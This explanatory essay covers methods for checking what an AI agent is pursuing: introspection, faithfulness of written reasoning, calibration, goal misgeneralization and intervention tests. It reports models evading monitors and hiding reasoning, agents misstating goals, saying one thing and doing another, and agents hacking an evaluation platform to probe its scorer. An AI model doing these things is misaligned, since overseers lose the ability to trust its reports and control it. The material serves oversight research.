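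More recent results are mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applied the same design to two models with about 8 billion parameters, which learned to predict how changes to a prompt would alter an answer. The outsider predicted this as well as the model itself. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted how often they would behave in certain ways. Their predictions correlated with their measured behaviour at 0.19 when they saw their own record and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. A different model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 with the same record. The second paper's results favour analysing logs over asking, at least for general habits.

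By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its own answer was a better guide to what it did in other cases than an explanation by another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. However, the other model always came from a different family, so the comparison can't show whether the advantage came from self-knowledge. Another model from the same family might have explained the answer equally well. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the evidence for privileged access mixed, which seems fair.

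These studies mostly test predictions and explanations of single answers or general tendencies. A running agent has a clear advantage over the models in them because its instructions, plans and recent results are all in its input. It can often name its goal correctly by reading these, without introspection. An outsider with the same text could do this too, but that doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know where the robot is going.

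### What written reasoning leaves out

An advantage of written reasoning is that the model produces it anyway. Researchers call it *faithful* if it reflects what led to the answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer always came first. The models then tended to pick the first option, and when asked to explain, they generally gave reasons unrelated to its position.

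Models trained to reason at length before answering do somewhat better, but they still omit a lot. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises a 2025 test in which researchers planted hints in the prompt. The reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

This is compatible with the strong influence of text that Okcu and colleagues found, because reasoning can largely determine an action and still leave out something that shaped the reasoning. Suppose the robot's model writes, "The battery is at 30%, so I'll go to the charger." That reasoning may send the robot to the charger. But if the model mentioned the battery only because a message from another system had suggested charging, the text omits the message's influence, which an investigator would most want to know about.

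Reasoning that improves a model's performance doesn't necessarily reflect its decision faithfully. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) draws this distinction for models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. When people evaluated a leading driving model, better reasoning didn't consistently come with greater improvement in its planned path. Extra training for faithfulness made a model 1.6 times as responsive to rare, altered scenarios as a leading alternative, so faithfulness and performance don't necessarily conflict.

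For safety, what matters in practice is *monitorability*, which is whether someone reading the agent's reasoning could catch it doing something wrong. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work in which models appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because their reasoning left out key factors.

Monitorability can fall as models improve. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, which reports a "substantial decrease" compared with previous models. In its safety overview, OpenAI says models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, a finding that comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also reports no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and says the model is less likely overall than its predecessor,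 GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions. The evasion finding therefore concerns what Astra can do, and doesn't show that it misreports its goals in ordinary use. Still, the absence of suspicious sentences in Astra's reasoning is weaker evidence than it was for earlier models.

Changes in model design could make the problem worse. Astra reportedly uses looped Transformers, which run activations through the same layers repeatedly, so they can do more computation between written words. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were alarmed less by the effect on Astra than by the possibility that other companies will extend the technique until people can't read a model's reasoning steps at all.

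### The announced step and the step taken

Before issuing a command, an agent often ends its reasoning by stating its next step, which anyone can compare with what it then does. Wang (2026) made this comparison for language models playing poker in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*. Some of the agents had to write their decision on a labelled line, such as "DECISION: call", before giving the move in a format the game software could read.

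| Model | Mismatch, labelled line | Mismatch, decision guessed from free text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.8% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 1.4% | not measurable |

The free-text figures come from a simple program that searched for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last match. Such a program can easily misread a sentence like "I could call here, but raising is stronger", so most of the apparent mismatch came from the program's errors. An agent whose announcements will be checked should write them in a fixed form, such as "GOAL: deliver parcel 12".

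The low rates are less impressive than they look, because the agent wrote the labelled decision just before the move, in the same reply, and could easily repeat a word from a few lines earlier. DeepSeek-Reasoner's rate also covers only the 62% of its replies that contained the label. The rates don't measure how often an agent that has received new information still sticks to a goal it announced ten steps earlier.

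Wang found more mismatches between the reasoning and the decision. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated a 42% chance of winning, correctly restated a rule that required a raise, and decided to call because its hand was "marginal". An observer who read only the calculation would have wrongly predicted a raise, but the labelled line gave the right answer, so an agent's conclusion can be a better guide to its action than its reasons. Such misapplied rules made up about a third of Haiku's classifiable errors but only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's. Nearly all of Haiku's (99.5%) erred toward caution. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut these errors from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions.

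With ordinary tools, the comparison is harder to define. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) separates three kinds of mismatch: the agent calls a different tool from the one it announced, calls the announced tool with different settings, or never makes the announced call. A call that comes a few steps late doesn't count as a mismatch. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) applies a broader test, in which the action must also advance the task. If the robot's model writes "I'll check the lift" and then checks the stairs, both tests would count a mismatch. If it checks the lift for the fifth time, only the broader test might count one, because the repeated check may not advance the task.

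*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) measures a related gap, between judging that a task needs a tool and calling one. It takes the share of cases in which the model judged correctly but acted wrongly and subtracts the share in which it judged wrongly but acted correctly. On tasks that always needed an outside tool, the difference was 42.58 percentage points for a version of Qwen3-235B without extended reasoning and 1.96 for a version with it. Reasoning clearly helped the model act on its judgement, but a difference near zero means only that the two kinds of mismatch were about equally common, so both could still occur.

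### Undecided, mistaken or misleading

Suppose the robot's model answers "deliver parcel 12" and the robot then goes to the charger. The simplest explanation is that the robot had not yet decided when asked. Language models tend to give a definite answer to a definite question, even when the next choice is still open. The asker can check for this by questioning several copies of the model and forcing a choice at several points. If the answers split between delivering and recharging, the most accurate report is "undecided", and the asker can try again a few steps later.

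Alternatively, the robot was already committed to recharging, and its report was wrong but sincere, in the limited sense that nothing in the model steered the answer away from the truth. The model may have repeated the order in its instructions or, like Turpin's models, given a reason that sounded typical. In that case, forced choices consistently favour the charger while the copies keep answering "deliver". The error shouldn't depend much on who is asking or on what will happen to the robot as a result.

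A model that deliberately misstates what it wants has the correct answer available but gives another because of its effect on the listener, so its answer can change with what it expects the listener to do. One test is to ask copies of the model under different conditions. If they answer "recharge" when told that nobody will act on the answer, but "deliver" when told that a supervisor will stop any robot that leaves its route, that is a serious warning sign of deliberate misstatement. It would be further evidence if a probe indicates "recharge" while the model writes "deliver", though an honest mistake could produce the same disagreement. The test can fail if the model recognises it as a test and gives the same false answer every time.

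*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes behaviour that could belong in either of the last two groups. In some episodes, an agent refused a harmful request in its text but attempted the unsafe action anyway. The mismatch alone doesn't show whether the refusal was a cover or a habit of wording with little connection to the part of the process that chose the tool.

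When a direct answer would be worth little, an investigator can infer a motive from what agents did and what they wrote to each other. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, did this in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. Two METR members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked, although the obvious guess was that they were after the answers.

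## Checking the answer against what the agent does

A stored goal, a planner's guess, an intention value, a probe's label and a sentence from a language model all make the same claim, which is that the agent is on its way to bringing about a named goal. One test therefore works for all of them. For the delivery robot, it has six steps:

1. Decide what counts as fulfilling each goal, and by when. "Deliver" might mean that the robot drops a parcel at the door within three time steps of the report. Without a deadline, almost every report of "deliver" comes true eventually.
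2. Log each report before the robot's next action, along with its probability if it has one. Hide the reports from people near the robot, because someone who reads "deliver" may hold the door open and so make the report come true.
3. Use fresh episodes that played no part in building the policy graph, training the probe, choosing the threshold or wording the question.
4. Score the reports.
5. Compare the scores with those of a simple control, such as answering "deliver" at every time step.
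6. Change the situation and see whether the robot responds as the reported goal implies.

In the first step, the asker should also decide how to handle awkward cases. If the log ends two steps after a report, the three-step deadline hasn't passed, so the asker should leave that report out. An asker who wants to know where the robot will go can count cancelled orders as failures, but one who wants to know what it intended at the time should set them aside.

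If a source gives no probability, the asker can use its past success rate instead or, with a language-model agent, ask ten copies and use the share that name the same goal. A planner's posterior is the probability that the robot *has* a goal, not that it will fulfil it. Before scoring a posterior as a forecast, the asker should therefore check old logs to see how often the robot fulfilled the goal when the posterior was that high.

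### Coverage and expected fulfilment

With a policy graph, the asker can compute two scores before collecting any new logs. Let S_C be the set of described states in which at least one intention value reaches the threshold C, and let I(s) be the highest intention value in state s. Then

coverage = Σ_{s ∈ S_C} P(s), and

expected fulfilment = Σ_{s ∈ S_C} P(s) I(s) / coverage.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use coverage, the share of time in which the system names an intention, to estimate how much of the agent's behaviour is interpretable. They use expected fulfilment, the average probability of the intentions the system names, to estimate how reliable the explanations are.

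Take the robot's deliveries with a three-step limit. At C = 0.8, the system answers "deliver" when the robot is in the corridor with a parcel (26.7% of the time, with a value of 0.855) and when it is at the door with one (24.0%, with a value of 0.993). Coverage is therefore 51%, and expected fulfilment is

(0.267 × 0.855 + 0.240 × 0.993) / 0.507 = 0.92.

Other thresholds give other pairs of scores:

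| Threshold C | Where the system answers "deliver" | Coverage | Expected fulfilment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Empty-handed, corridor, door | 93% | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | Corridor, door | 51% | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | Door | 24% | 0.99 |

As a baseline for this table, answering "deliver" at every time step would be right 68% of the time with 100% coverage, according to the same graph. The scores at C = 0.5 are hardly better than that. At C = 0.8, the system loses half the answers, but the rest are much more reliable.

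Plotting these pairs for every threshold produces a curve. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues compare state descriptions by their curves and treat the area under each curve as a measure of how explainable the agent is. A larger area means the asker gives up less coverage for each gain in expected fulfilment. But the area also includes thresholds that nobody would choose, so an asker who needs answers to be right nine times in ten should compare the curves at that point.

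Adding desires to the list also moves the curve. If the robot's list includes recharging, the system can also answer while the robot is charging. At C = 0.8, coverage rises to 58% and expected fulfilment to 0.93. Adding desires can change reliability as well as interpretability, although Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues write that it would raise interpretability without affecting reliability. A new desire whose values are barely above the threshold lowers the average, and an empty one such as "do something", which has an intention value of 1 in every state, can raise both scores to 100%. High scores are therefore useful only if the asker would learn something from the listed goals.

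### What the scores were in Overcooked

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues computed both scores for their Overcooked agents at C = 0.5, using D1, the simplest of their state descriptions. Their best result was for an agent trained from scratch with another learner in Random 0, the kitchen divided by a counter. The system assigned this agent an intention 77% of the time, with an expected fulfilment of 91%.

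In the cramped Simple kitchen, one partner mostly cooked and the other mostly served. Expected fulfilment was again very high, but coverage for the agents that served soup was only about 15%. The researchers say these agents appear to be idle most of the time. Low coverage may therefore be correct, since an agent waiting for soup to cook may have no listed desire that it is likely to fulfil. The short list of desires could also explain part of the low coverage, because it doesn't include fetching a dish while the soup cooks.

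A partner can lower coverage too. In Random 0, the agent trained to play with an imitation of a human had far lower coverage than the agent with the 77% score. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues found that the lower-coverage agent spent 80% of its time waiting for its partner to pass onions across the counter.

The agent that acted at random also had a high expected fulfilment, although its coverage was below 0.1%. This is partly because expected fulfilment averages only values that have reached the threshold, so at C = 0.5 it can't be below 0.5 for any agent that gets an answer. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues attribute the result to a few states from which even random moves tend to fulfil a desire.

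Sampling error is another possible cause. A coverage of 0.1% corresponds to at most 600 of the 600,000 recorded steps, possibly spread over many states. Suppose the random agent was at the serving tile with soup only twice and chose "interact" both times. The graph would give serving a value of 1 there, although the agent chooses "interact" only one time in six. The threshold selects states where chance raised the value in this way and excludes those where chance lowered it. New episodes would show which explanation is right, because values raised by chance would fall and accurate ones would not.

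### Why the graph can't check itself

Expected fulfilment comes from the same graph as the reports, so if the description omits something that matters, such as the robot's battery level, both the reports and the score are wrong.

The results on Random 0 are a reason to take this seriously. For the agent trained with an imitation human, only the surrogates using D3 and D4 could score there, yet the curves of coverage against expected fulfilment hardly differed between the four descriptions. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues note that the surrogates' results would lead one to expect a difference. The D1 surrogate's failure doesn't prove that the D1 scores are wrong, because a surrogate that gets stuck in one place can score nothing even if its graph is accurate elsewhere. But the curves didn't show a problem that was obvious when the surrogates played.

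The asker therefore needs a third score, the *fulfilment rate*, which is the share of reported intentions that the agent carried out in new logs. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues don't report one, so the 91% for their best agent is a forecast that still needs checking. Their closest evidence is a plot of one further run in Random 0, in which high intention values were usually followed by fulfilment.

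### Promised and actual rates

Suppose the asker tests the robot on new trips at C = 0.8 and collects 100 reports of "deliver" from the corridor and 100 from the door. The results are:

| Where the report was made | Stated probability | Kept | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.855 | 60 of 100 | 0.305 |
| Door | 0.993 | 97 of 100 | 0.030 |
| Both | 0.924 on average | 157 of 200 | 0.167 |

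The graph predicted a rate of 92%, but the robot achieved 78.5%. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from the corridor. If the true probability there were 0.855, the standard error over 100 independent reports would be about 0.035, so the observed 0.60 is seven standard errors too low. The evidence of a problem at the door is much weaker, because three or more failures would occur about 3% of the time even if the true probability were 0.993.

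Reports from the same trip aren't independent, though. If the agent reports once in the corridor and again at the door, the same delivery determines whether both reports are right, so the asker can get more realistic error margins by keeping one report per trip or by resampling whole trips.

A source is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often its reports come true. For example, reports at 0.855 should come true 85.5% of the time. To check this, the asker groups reports with similar probabilities and compares each group's average probability with its fulfilment rate. Comparing only the overall averages could hide errors that cancel out. A source whose probabilities are too high in the corridor and too low at the door could have the right overall average and still mislead people in both places.

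Calibration alone doesn't make a source useful. A source that gave every report a probability of 0.785 would be calibrated in this test, but it couldn't tell anyone that a robot at the door is a safer bet than one in the corridor. The *Brier score* rewards both qualities. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the agent fulfilled the goal and 0 if it didn't:

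Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p − o)².

A perfect source scores 0, and one that always reports 0.5 scores 0.25. A report of 0.855 adds (0.855 − 1)² = 0.021 to the sum if the robot delivers and 0.855² = 0.731 if it doesn't, so confident mistakes raise the score a lot.

The robot's 200 reports score 0.167. Always saying 78.5% would score almost the same, 0.785 × 0.215 = 0.169. The graph is still informative, because reports from the door came true far more often than reports from the corridor. Telling the two apart improved the score by 0.034, but the wrong probabilities, mainly the one for the corridor, worsened it by 0.033.

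The asker could easily fix this by replacing the stated probabilities with the observed rates of 0.60 and 0.97, which would give a score of 0.135. These rates come from the same trips, so they need testing on new ones. With the new rates, the system should no longer name an intention in the corridor at C = 0.8, although it could still do so at C = 0.5.

Brier scores are comparable only if the sources report at the same moments. A source that answers only when the agent is at the door will beat one that also answers when the agent is in the corridor. The asker can publish coverage next to the score or, better, have each source give a probability for every listed goal at every time step, including those below the threshold.

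### The agent that seemed to want a coin

A reported goal can pass all these checks and still be the wrong one. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agents earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

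When the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, anyone watching the trained agent would have reported that it wanted the coin. That answer would have had the same fulfilment rate and Brier score as "go to the right-hand end", even in new levels of the same kind, because the agent always achieved both goals together. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and skilfully made its way to the end of the level.

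Even then, the agent often picked up the coin because it was in the way. Langosco and colleagues allowed for this by measuring how often an agent would collect an invisible coin. *CoinRun* (2023), a later test, reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. It suggests that the small difference may only reflect better avoidance of monsters, lava and dead ends. Without the baseline, 59% could have seemed like moderately good evidence that the agent wanted the coin.

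"Go to the right-hand end" was also ambiguous, because the agent might have been heading for the wall or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, so "move right" was the better description.

The researchers also examined the critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward during training. It gave the highest values to positions at the wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference to these values. Someone who decoded the agent's goal from the critic would have answered "reach the wall", which is neither what the agent was trained to do nor what it did.

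Two other games produced similar results. One agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time, so it had been following the colour. Another agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display.

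Later work found that more varied training can produce an agent that pursues the coin itself. Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and got the same failure, but an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect them wherever they were. Langosco and colleagues had already seen a large improvement when only 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. *CoinRun* describes a different remedy, which is to let the agent keep learning in the new levels without any reward information there. In one example, this agent goes back for a coin in a situation where the standard agent stays stuck.

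These results mean that the report "get the coin" can be true of one agent and false of another that behaves identically in ordinary levels. More episodes of the same kind won't reveal the difference, so the asker has to find or create situations in which the candidate goals lead to different behaviour.

### Three changes to try

An asker can move the target, block the usual route, or bring about the outcome another way and see whether the agent stops. Suppose the robot is taking parcel 12 to the door, where the recipient is waiting. The table shows the behaviour to expect under three explanations of what the robot is doing, assuming it notices each change.

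| Change | It intends to get the parcel to the recipient | It intends to reach the door | It is repeating a fixed series of moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recipient moves to another room | Goes to the new room | Goes to the door | Goes to the door |
| Someone blocks the corridor | Takes another route | Takes another route | Gets stuck |
| A colleague gives the recipient the parcel | Stops or starts another job | Continues to the door | Continues to the door |

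Blocking the route separates a goal from a routine, but only the other two changes can separate the first two goals from each other. The asker should write down such predictions before the test, because almost any behaviour can seem to fit a favourite goal afterwards.

Each change also needs a control. If a colleague takes the parcel off the tray and the robot stops, the robot may only have reacted to a person standing in front of it. So in half the trials, the colleague should walk up, touch the tray and leave the parcel there. If the robot stops in 18 of 20 trials with the parcel removed and 2 of 20 with it left in place, the loss of the parcel is a convincing explanation for the stops.

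An agent may also fail because it can't handle a new situation. A robot stuck behind a cardboard box may still intend to make its delivery but be unable to steer around the box. To tell a wrong goal from a breakdown, Langosco and colleagues compare how probable the agent's path is under a range of possible goals with how probable it is under a range of policies that have no goal. In a small grid world, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that an agent that went to the target's old location was pursuing some goal, and 0.07 for an agent that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. A simpler check is to see whether the robot gets round the box when a person steers it or when it has another errand.

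Someone who has only logs can't run these tests, but the logs may record events that serve the same purpose, such as a recipient moving, a corridor closing or a customer cancelling an order while a robot is on its way. These events are weaker evidence than planned changes because other things may change at the same time. If corridors usually close at night, for instance, the robot's battery may also be low then, and that could be affecting its behavior.

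### What the formal definitions add

The third change, bringing about the outcome by other means, comes close to a definition of intention that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) propose in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Under their definition, roughly, someone who takes an action intends an outcome if they wouldn't have taken the action had it made no difference to that outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that the agent maximises expected utility, where utility is a number for how good each result is, and use this to work out what the agent would have done instead.

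Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on this. In their version, the agent intends an outcome if some alternative action would have been just as good for it, provided that the alternative was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. If π is what the agent does, π̂ is the alternative and Y is the intended outcome, the condition is

E[utility of π] ≤ E[utility of π̂, with Y fixed as it would be under π].

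Suppose a delivery is worth 10 to the robot and the trip subtracts 2. Going is worth 8, and staying put is worth 0. If the parcel were certain to arrive anyway, staying put would be worth 10 and the robot would not go, so it intends the delivery. The trip also makes noise in the corridor. If the noise were certain anyway, staying put would still be worth 0 and the robot would still go, so the noise is a side effect.

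Intermediate steps pass the same test. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that gets beans and operates an espresso machine to fetch coffee. It intends both steps, since it could skip either one if somebody else had already done it. So "get beans" and "fetch coffee" can both be right answers, as with the entries in a goal stack.

The check is harder when the agent has two reasons to act. Suppose the charger is next to the door, and delivering and charging are worth 5 each. The trip still costs 2, so going is worth 8. If a colleague delivers the parcel, staying put is worth only 5, and the robot goes anyway. It would stay only if both outcomes were guaranteed. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed together, would remove the reason to act, and count everything in that set as intended. So a robot that keeps going after losing its parcel may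 still have intended to deliver it, among other things. The researchers acknowledge that testing every combination is infeasible in practice.

The definition also excludes outcomes that the agent can't affect. For example, a robot without a charger doesn't intend its battery to run out, although the policy graph gives that outcome an intention value of 1.

According to Ward and colleagues, the full definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner can get such cases wrong. In their example, a program recommends videos to maximise watching time. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best possible result for the program, although the program has no influence over whether this happens. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the program intends the user to "watch" only when the user is asleep. Ward and colleagues' definition implies that it intends the user to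 watch when its recommendations cause the watching, which is surely the better answer.

### Testing behaviour without knowing the utility

An outsider rarely knows an agent's utility, so Ward and colleagues add a purely behavioural definition: an agent intended an outcome if it changes its policy once that outcome is guaranteed. They apply this to the CoinRun agents by placing the coin directly in front of them. The agent from the original training still travels to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. The agent from the varied training no longer heads for the end, so it did intend to get the coin.

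The behavioural definition provably agrees with the utility-based one if the agent always finds the best policy after any change and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. Trained agents often don't meet these conditions. For example, an agent may finish a pointless trip out of habit, or change course because an unfamiliar scene confuses it. The behavioural definition is also very broad, since anything that adapts to changes can satisfy it. A positive result is therefore more convincing if the agent is generally good at adjusting to new situations.

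Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. When a user wrote that they might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the message added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural definition, it had intended to get the user to seek help. In another test, GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said it, but carried on when the user said "apple".

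A third test shows how the method can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4. When the researchers added a sentence in which the user claimed to already know how to make C-4, the model refused. Fixing the outcome changed the behaviour, so a naive reading is that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

Ward and colleagues offer two other readings. The added sentence may have alerted the model to what it was translating, in which case it hadn't meant to teach anyone about C-4. Or the model may have known all along, and the explicit mention of C-4 changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. In that case, they say, the model may have intended to instruct the user.

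A sham version of the edit would help here, as it did with the robot. The asker could add a sentence that mentions C-4 without guaranteeing the outcome, such as "I don't know how to make C-4." If the model refuses that request too, the word caused the change, not the user's knowledge. The asker should also run each version many times, since a single pair of replies can differ by chance.

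## Finding out why an answer failed

A poor fulfilment rate shows that something is wrong with the reports but doesn't identify the problem. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest plotting the agent's intention values over a run and looking for two symptoms. One is a long gap in which no value reaches the commitment threshold, so there is nothing to report. The other is a reported intention whose value either drops below the threshold before the agent fulfils the goal or stays high for a long time while nothing happens. The asker then has to examine only these stretches instead of every state in the graph.

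If the agent can no longer be observed, the researchers allow simulated runs, in which a program draws actions and next states from the policy graph. These runs can reveal gaps, but they are of little use for studying unfulfilled reports. A simulated agent behaves exactly as the graph predicts, so it fulfils its reports at the predicted rate even if the real agent doesn't. It also never enters a state that is missing from the graph.

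### Six causes and how to tell them apart

A gap may only mean that the threshold is too high, as it may be for the empty-handed delivery robot at C = 0.8. If a reasonable change of threshold doesn't help, the asker can look for one of these causes:

| Cause | Usual symptom | What to look for in the log |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has a goal that isn't on the list | Gap or unkept report | Orderly behaviour that ends in the same place or with the same action each time |
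| The agent lacks something it needs | Gap | It waits, and resumes as soon as the item arrives or the way is clear |
| Two goals compete | Unkept report | Both values were high, and the agent fulfilled the other goal |
| The description merges different situations | Unkept report | Kept and unkept reports differ in a fact that the description omits |
| The agent is erratic | Either | It acts differently in identical full states |
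| The state is new | Gap | The graph has no entry for it |

A new state is the easiest cause to check because it takes a single lookup. "Erratic" should be the last diagnosis, since any behaviour looks random to someone who hasn't recorded the fact it depends on.

The remedy also needs checking. If the robot's gaps all end at the repair bench, the asker can add "dock at the repair bench" to the list of desires. The new desire will fill those gaps because it was chosen to fit them, so the asker should check whether it also fills gaps in later logs.

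### One run in Random 0

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues examined one run in Random 0, the kitchen divided by a counter. The agent had learned to play with a partner that imitates a human and has to pass it onions and dishes over the counter. The plot of the agent's intention values had three problem regions.

Between steps 40 and 70, the agent had high values for cooking in both pots, but it eventually used only one. The routes to the two pots differ only in the last move before the agent puts the onion in, which is up for one pot and right for the other. The researchers found that the agent switched between the pots in no particular order and concluded that it was choosing at random. They suggest having the agent prioritize a pot that isn't cooking. The asker can also fix the answer without changing the agent, by adding a desire to put an onion in *either* pot, which the agent would have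 fulfilled.

Between steps 200 and 280, no value reached the threshold. The recorded states offer a simpler explanation than an unlisted goal. Both pots held soup, so the only useful task left was to deliver it, but the agent had no dish and its partner kept putting onions on the counter instead of a dish. "It is waiting for a dish" would have been a better answer than "no intention can be named". Someone with access to the game could check this by placing a dish on the counter and seeing whether the agent uses it to serve the soup.

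From step 300 to the end, the agent held soup beside the serving tile but didn't deliver it. An onion lay on the counter in front of it. The agent alternated between trying to interact with the onion and turning to face another way. The interactions had no effect because its hands were full. This state never occurred in the logs used to build the graph.

The researchers hypothesize that the agent had learned to keep the counter clear of onions, because they leave no room for dishes, and had never seen an onion there while carrying soup. They think the partner probably led to this situation by filling the counter with onions during the earlier wait. An asker who looked only at the end of the run could have blamed the agent for a problem that began a hundred steps earlier. The hypothesis is plausible but untested. A simple test would be to remove the onion and see whether the agent then serves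 the soup, as the hypothesis predicts.

This last region also shows a risk of filling in a missing state from the most similar recorded one, as Domènech i Vila and colleagues did for their surrogates. The closest recorded state would probably have been one where the agent had soup beside the serving tile and no onion in front of it. The answer would then have been "serve soup", with a high probability, even though the agent was stuck.

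### Why State 11 stood at 0.505

In State 11, in the Simple kitchen, the agent holds a dish in front of finished soup, yet its value for serving is only 0.505. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues traced this to the partner, which is standing close to the dishes and often takes one. If the agent then scoops the soup from the kitchen's only pot, the partner is left holding a dish it can't use and stops cooking. The agent therefore often lets the partner serve. This can be sensible because both agents get the points whoever delivers, even though it makes "serve soup" an unkept report.

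For comparison, the preprint describes a State 84 using D1, the description that leaves out the partner. The agent again holds a dish in front of finished soup, with the onions and the serving tile in the same directions, but its value for serving is 0.82. This fits the explanation, because D1 averages over all the places where the partner might be, and the agent should be less likely to serve when the partner is near the dishes. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the two papers print the same plan with the same intermediate values for both states, which would be a surprising coincidence if the values came from different graphs.

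A better test would be to check, for every recorded visit to State 11, whether the partner picked up a dish in the next few steps. If the explanation is right, the agent should nearly always serve when the partner didn't and rarely serve when it did. The researchers don't publish these counts.

### The broken lift

The delivery robot kept only 60 of its 100 reports from the corridor, although the graph gave each a probability of 0.855. To find out why, the asker can compare the kept and unkept reports on facts that the description omits, such as the battery level, the time of day and whether the lift was working. Suppose the lift makes the difference:

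| Lift | Reports of "deliver" | Kept | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 65 | 59 | 0.91 |
| Broken | 35 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Both | 100 | 60 | 0.60 |

The overall rate of 0.60 averages two very different situations, with a rate of 0.91 when the lift works and 0.03 when it is broken. If the robot behaved the same way when the asker collected the original logs, the earlier figure of 0.855 implies that the lift was broken on only about 6% of corridor visits, since 0.94 × 0.91 + 0.06 × 0.03 ≈ 0.86. Merging the two situations did little harm until the lift began to break down more often.

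The repair is to add "lift working" to the description and count again. This is possible only if the logs contain the state of the lift. The corridor state then becomes two states. At C = 0.8, the answer is "deliver" when the lift is working, and no intention can be named when it is broken. The system now answers on 65 of the 100 corridor visits instead of all of them, but the answers are far better:

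| Probability given for delivery from the corridor | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 0.855 every time | 0.305 |
| 0.60 every time | 0.240 |
| 0.91 with the lift working, 0.03 with it broken | 0.064 |

The split also matters before the robot reaches the corridor. An empty-handed robot picks up a parcel 60% of the time, so its chance of delivering within three steps is about 0.6 × 0.91 = 0.55 with the lift working and 0.02 with it broken. If the asker splits only the corridor state, the empty-handed state still averages over the two lift conditions.

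An asker who compares the reports on fifty facts will probably find a few that separate them by chance, so the new description needs testing on new trips. The rate for the broken lift comes from only 35 reports, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.15, but that is still far below any sensible threshold.

After the repair, the asker knows when the robot won't deliver but not whether it still intends to. A robot that waits in front of the broken lift has probably kept its goal, while one that leaves to charge may have dropped it. Both have a low value for delivery.

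### Unwilling or unable

Montese addresses this problem in a doctoral paper. An intention value combines how often the agent chooses the actions that lead to a goal, P(a|s), with how often those actions work, P(s'|s,a). A high value can therefore mean that the agent is strongly motivated, that the goal is easy to reach, or both.

Montese's remedy is a second number, the *potential intention*. This is the highest intention value the agent could reach if it were able to choose all its actions until it achieved the desire. In the calculation, the best action replaces the average over the agent's usual ones:

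PI_d(s) = max_a Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) PI_d(s'),

where fulfilling the desire counts as 1.

Take the robot in the corridor with a parcel, where its three-step value for delivery is 0.855. There are two possible reasons for the 10% of visits on which it doesn't reach the door:

| Reason for the 10% loss | Intention value | Potential intention |
|---|---|---|
| The robot chooses to go and charge | 0.855 | 1 |
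| Something blocks the corridor, and the robot has to turn back to the charger | 0.855 | 0.9 |

In the first case, the robot could deliver every time by always going to the door and dropping the parcel. In the second, even perfect choices would succeed only nine times in ten. In both cases the robot itself chooses to step back from the door occasionally, so this doesn't lower the potential. Dividing the intention value by the potential gives the fraction of the best possible chance of delivery that the robot achieves, which is 0.855 if it chooses to charge and 0.95 if something blocks its way.

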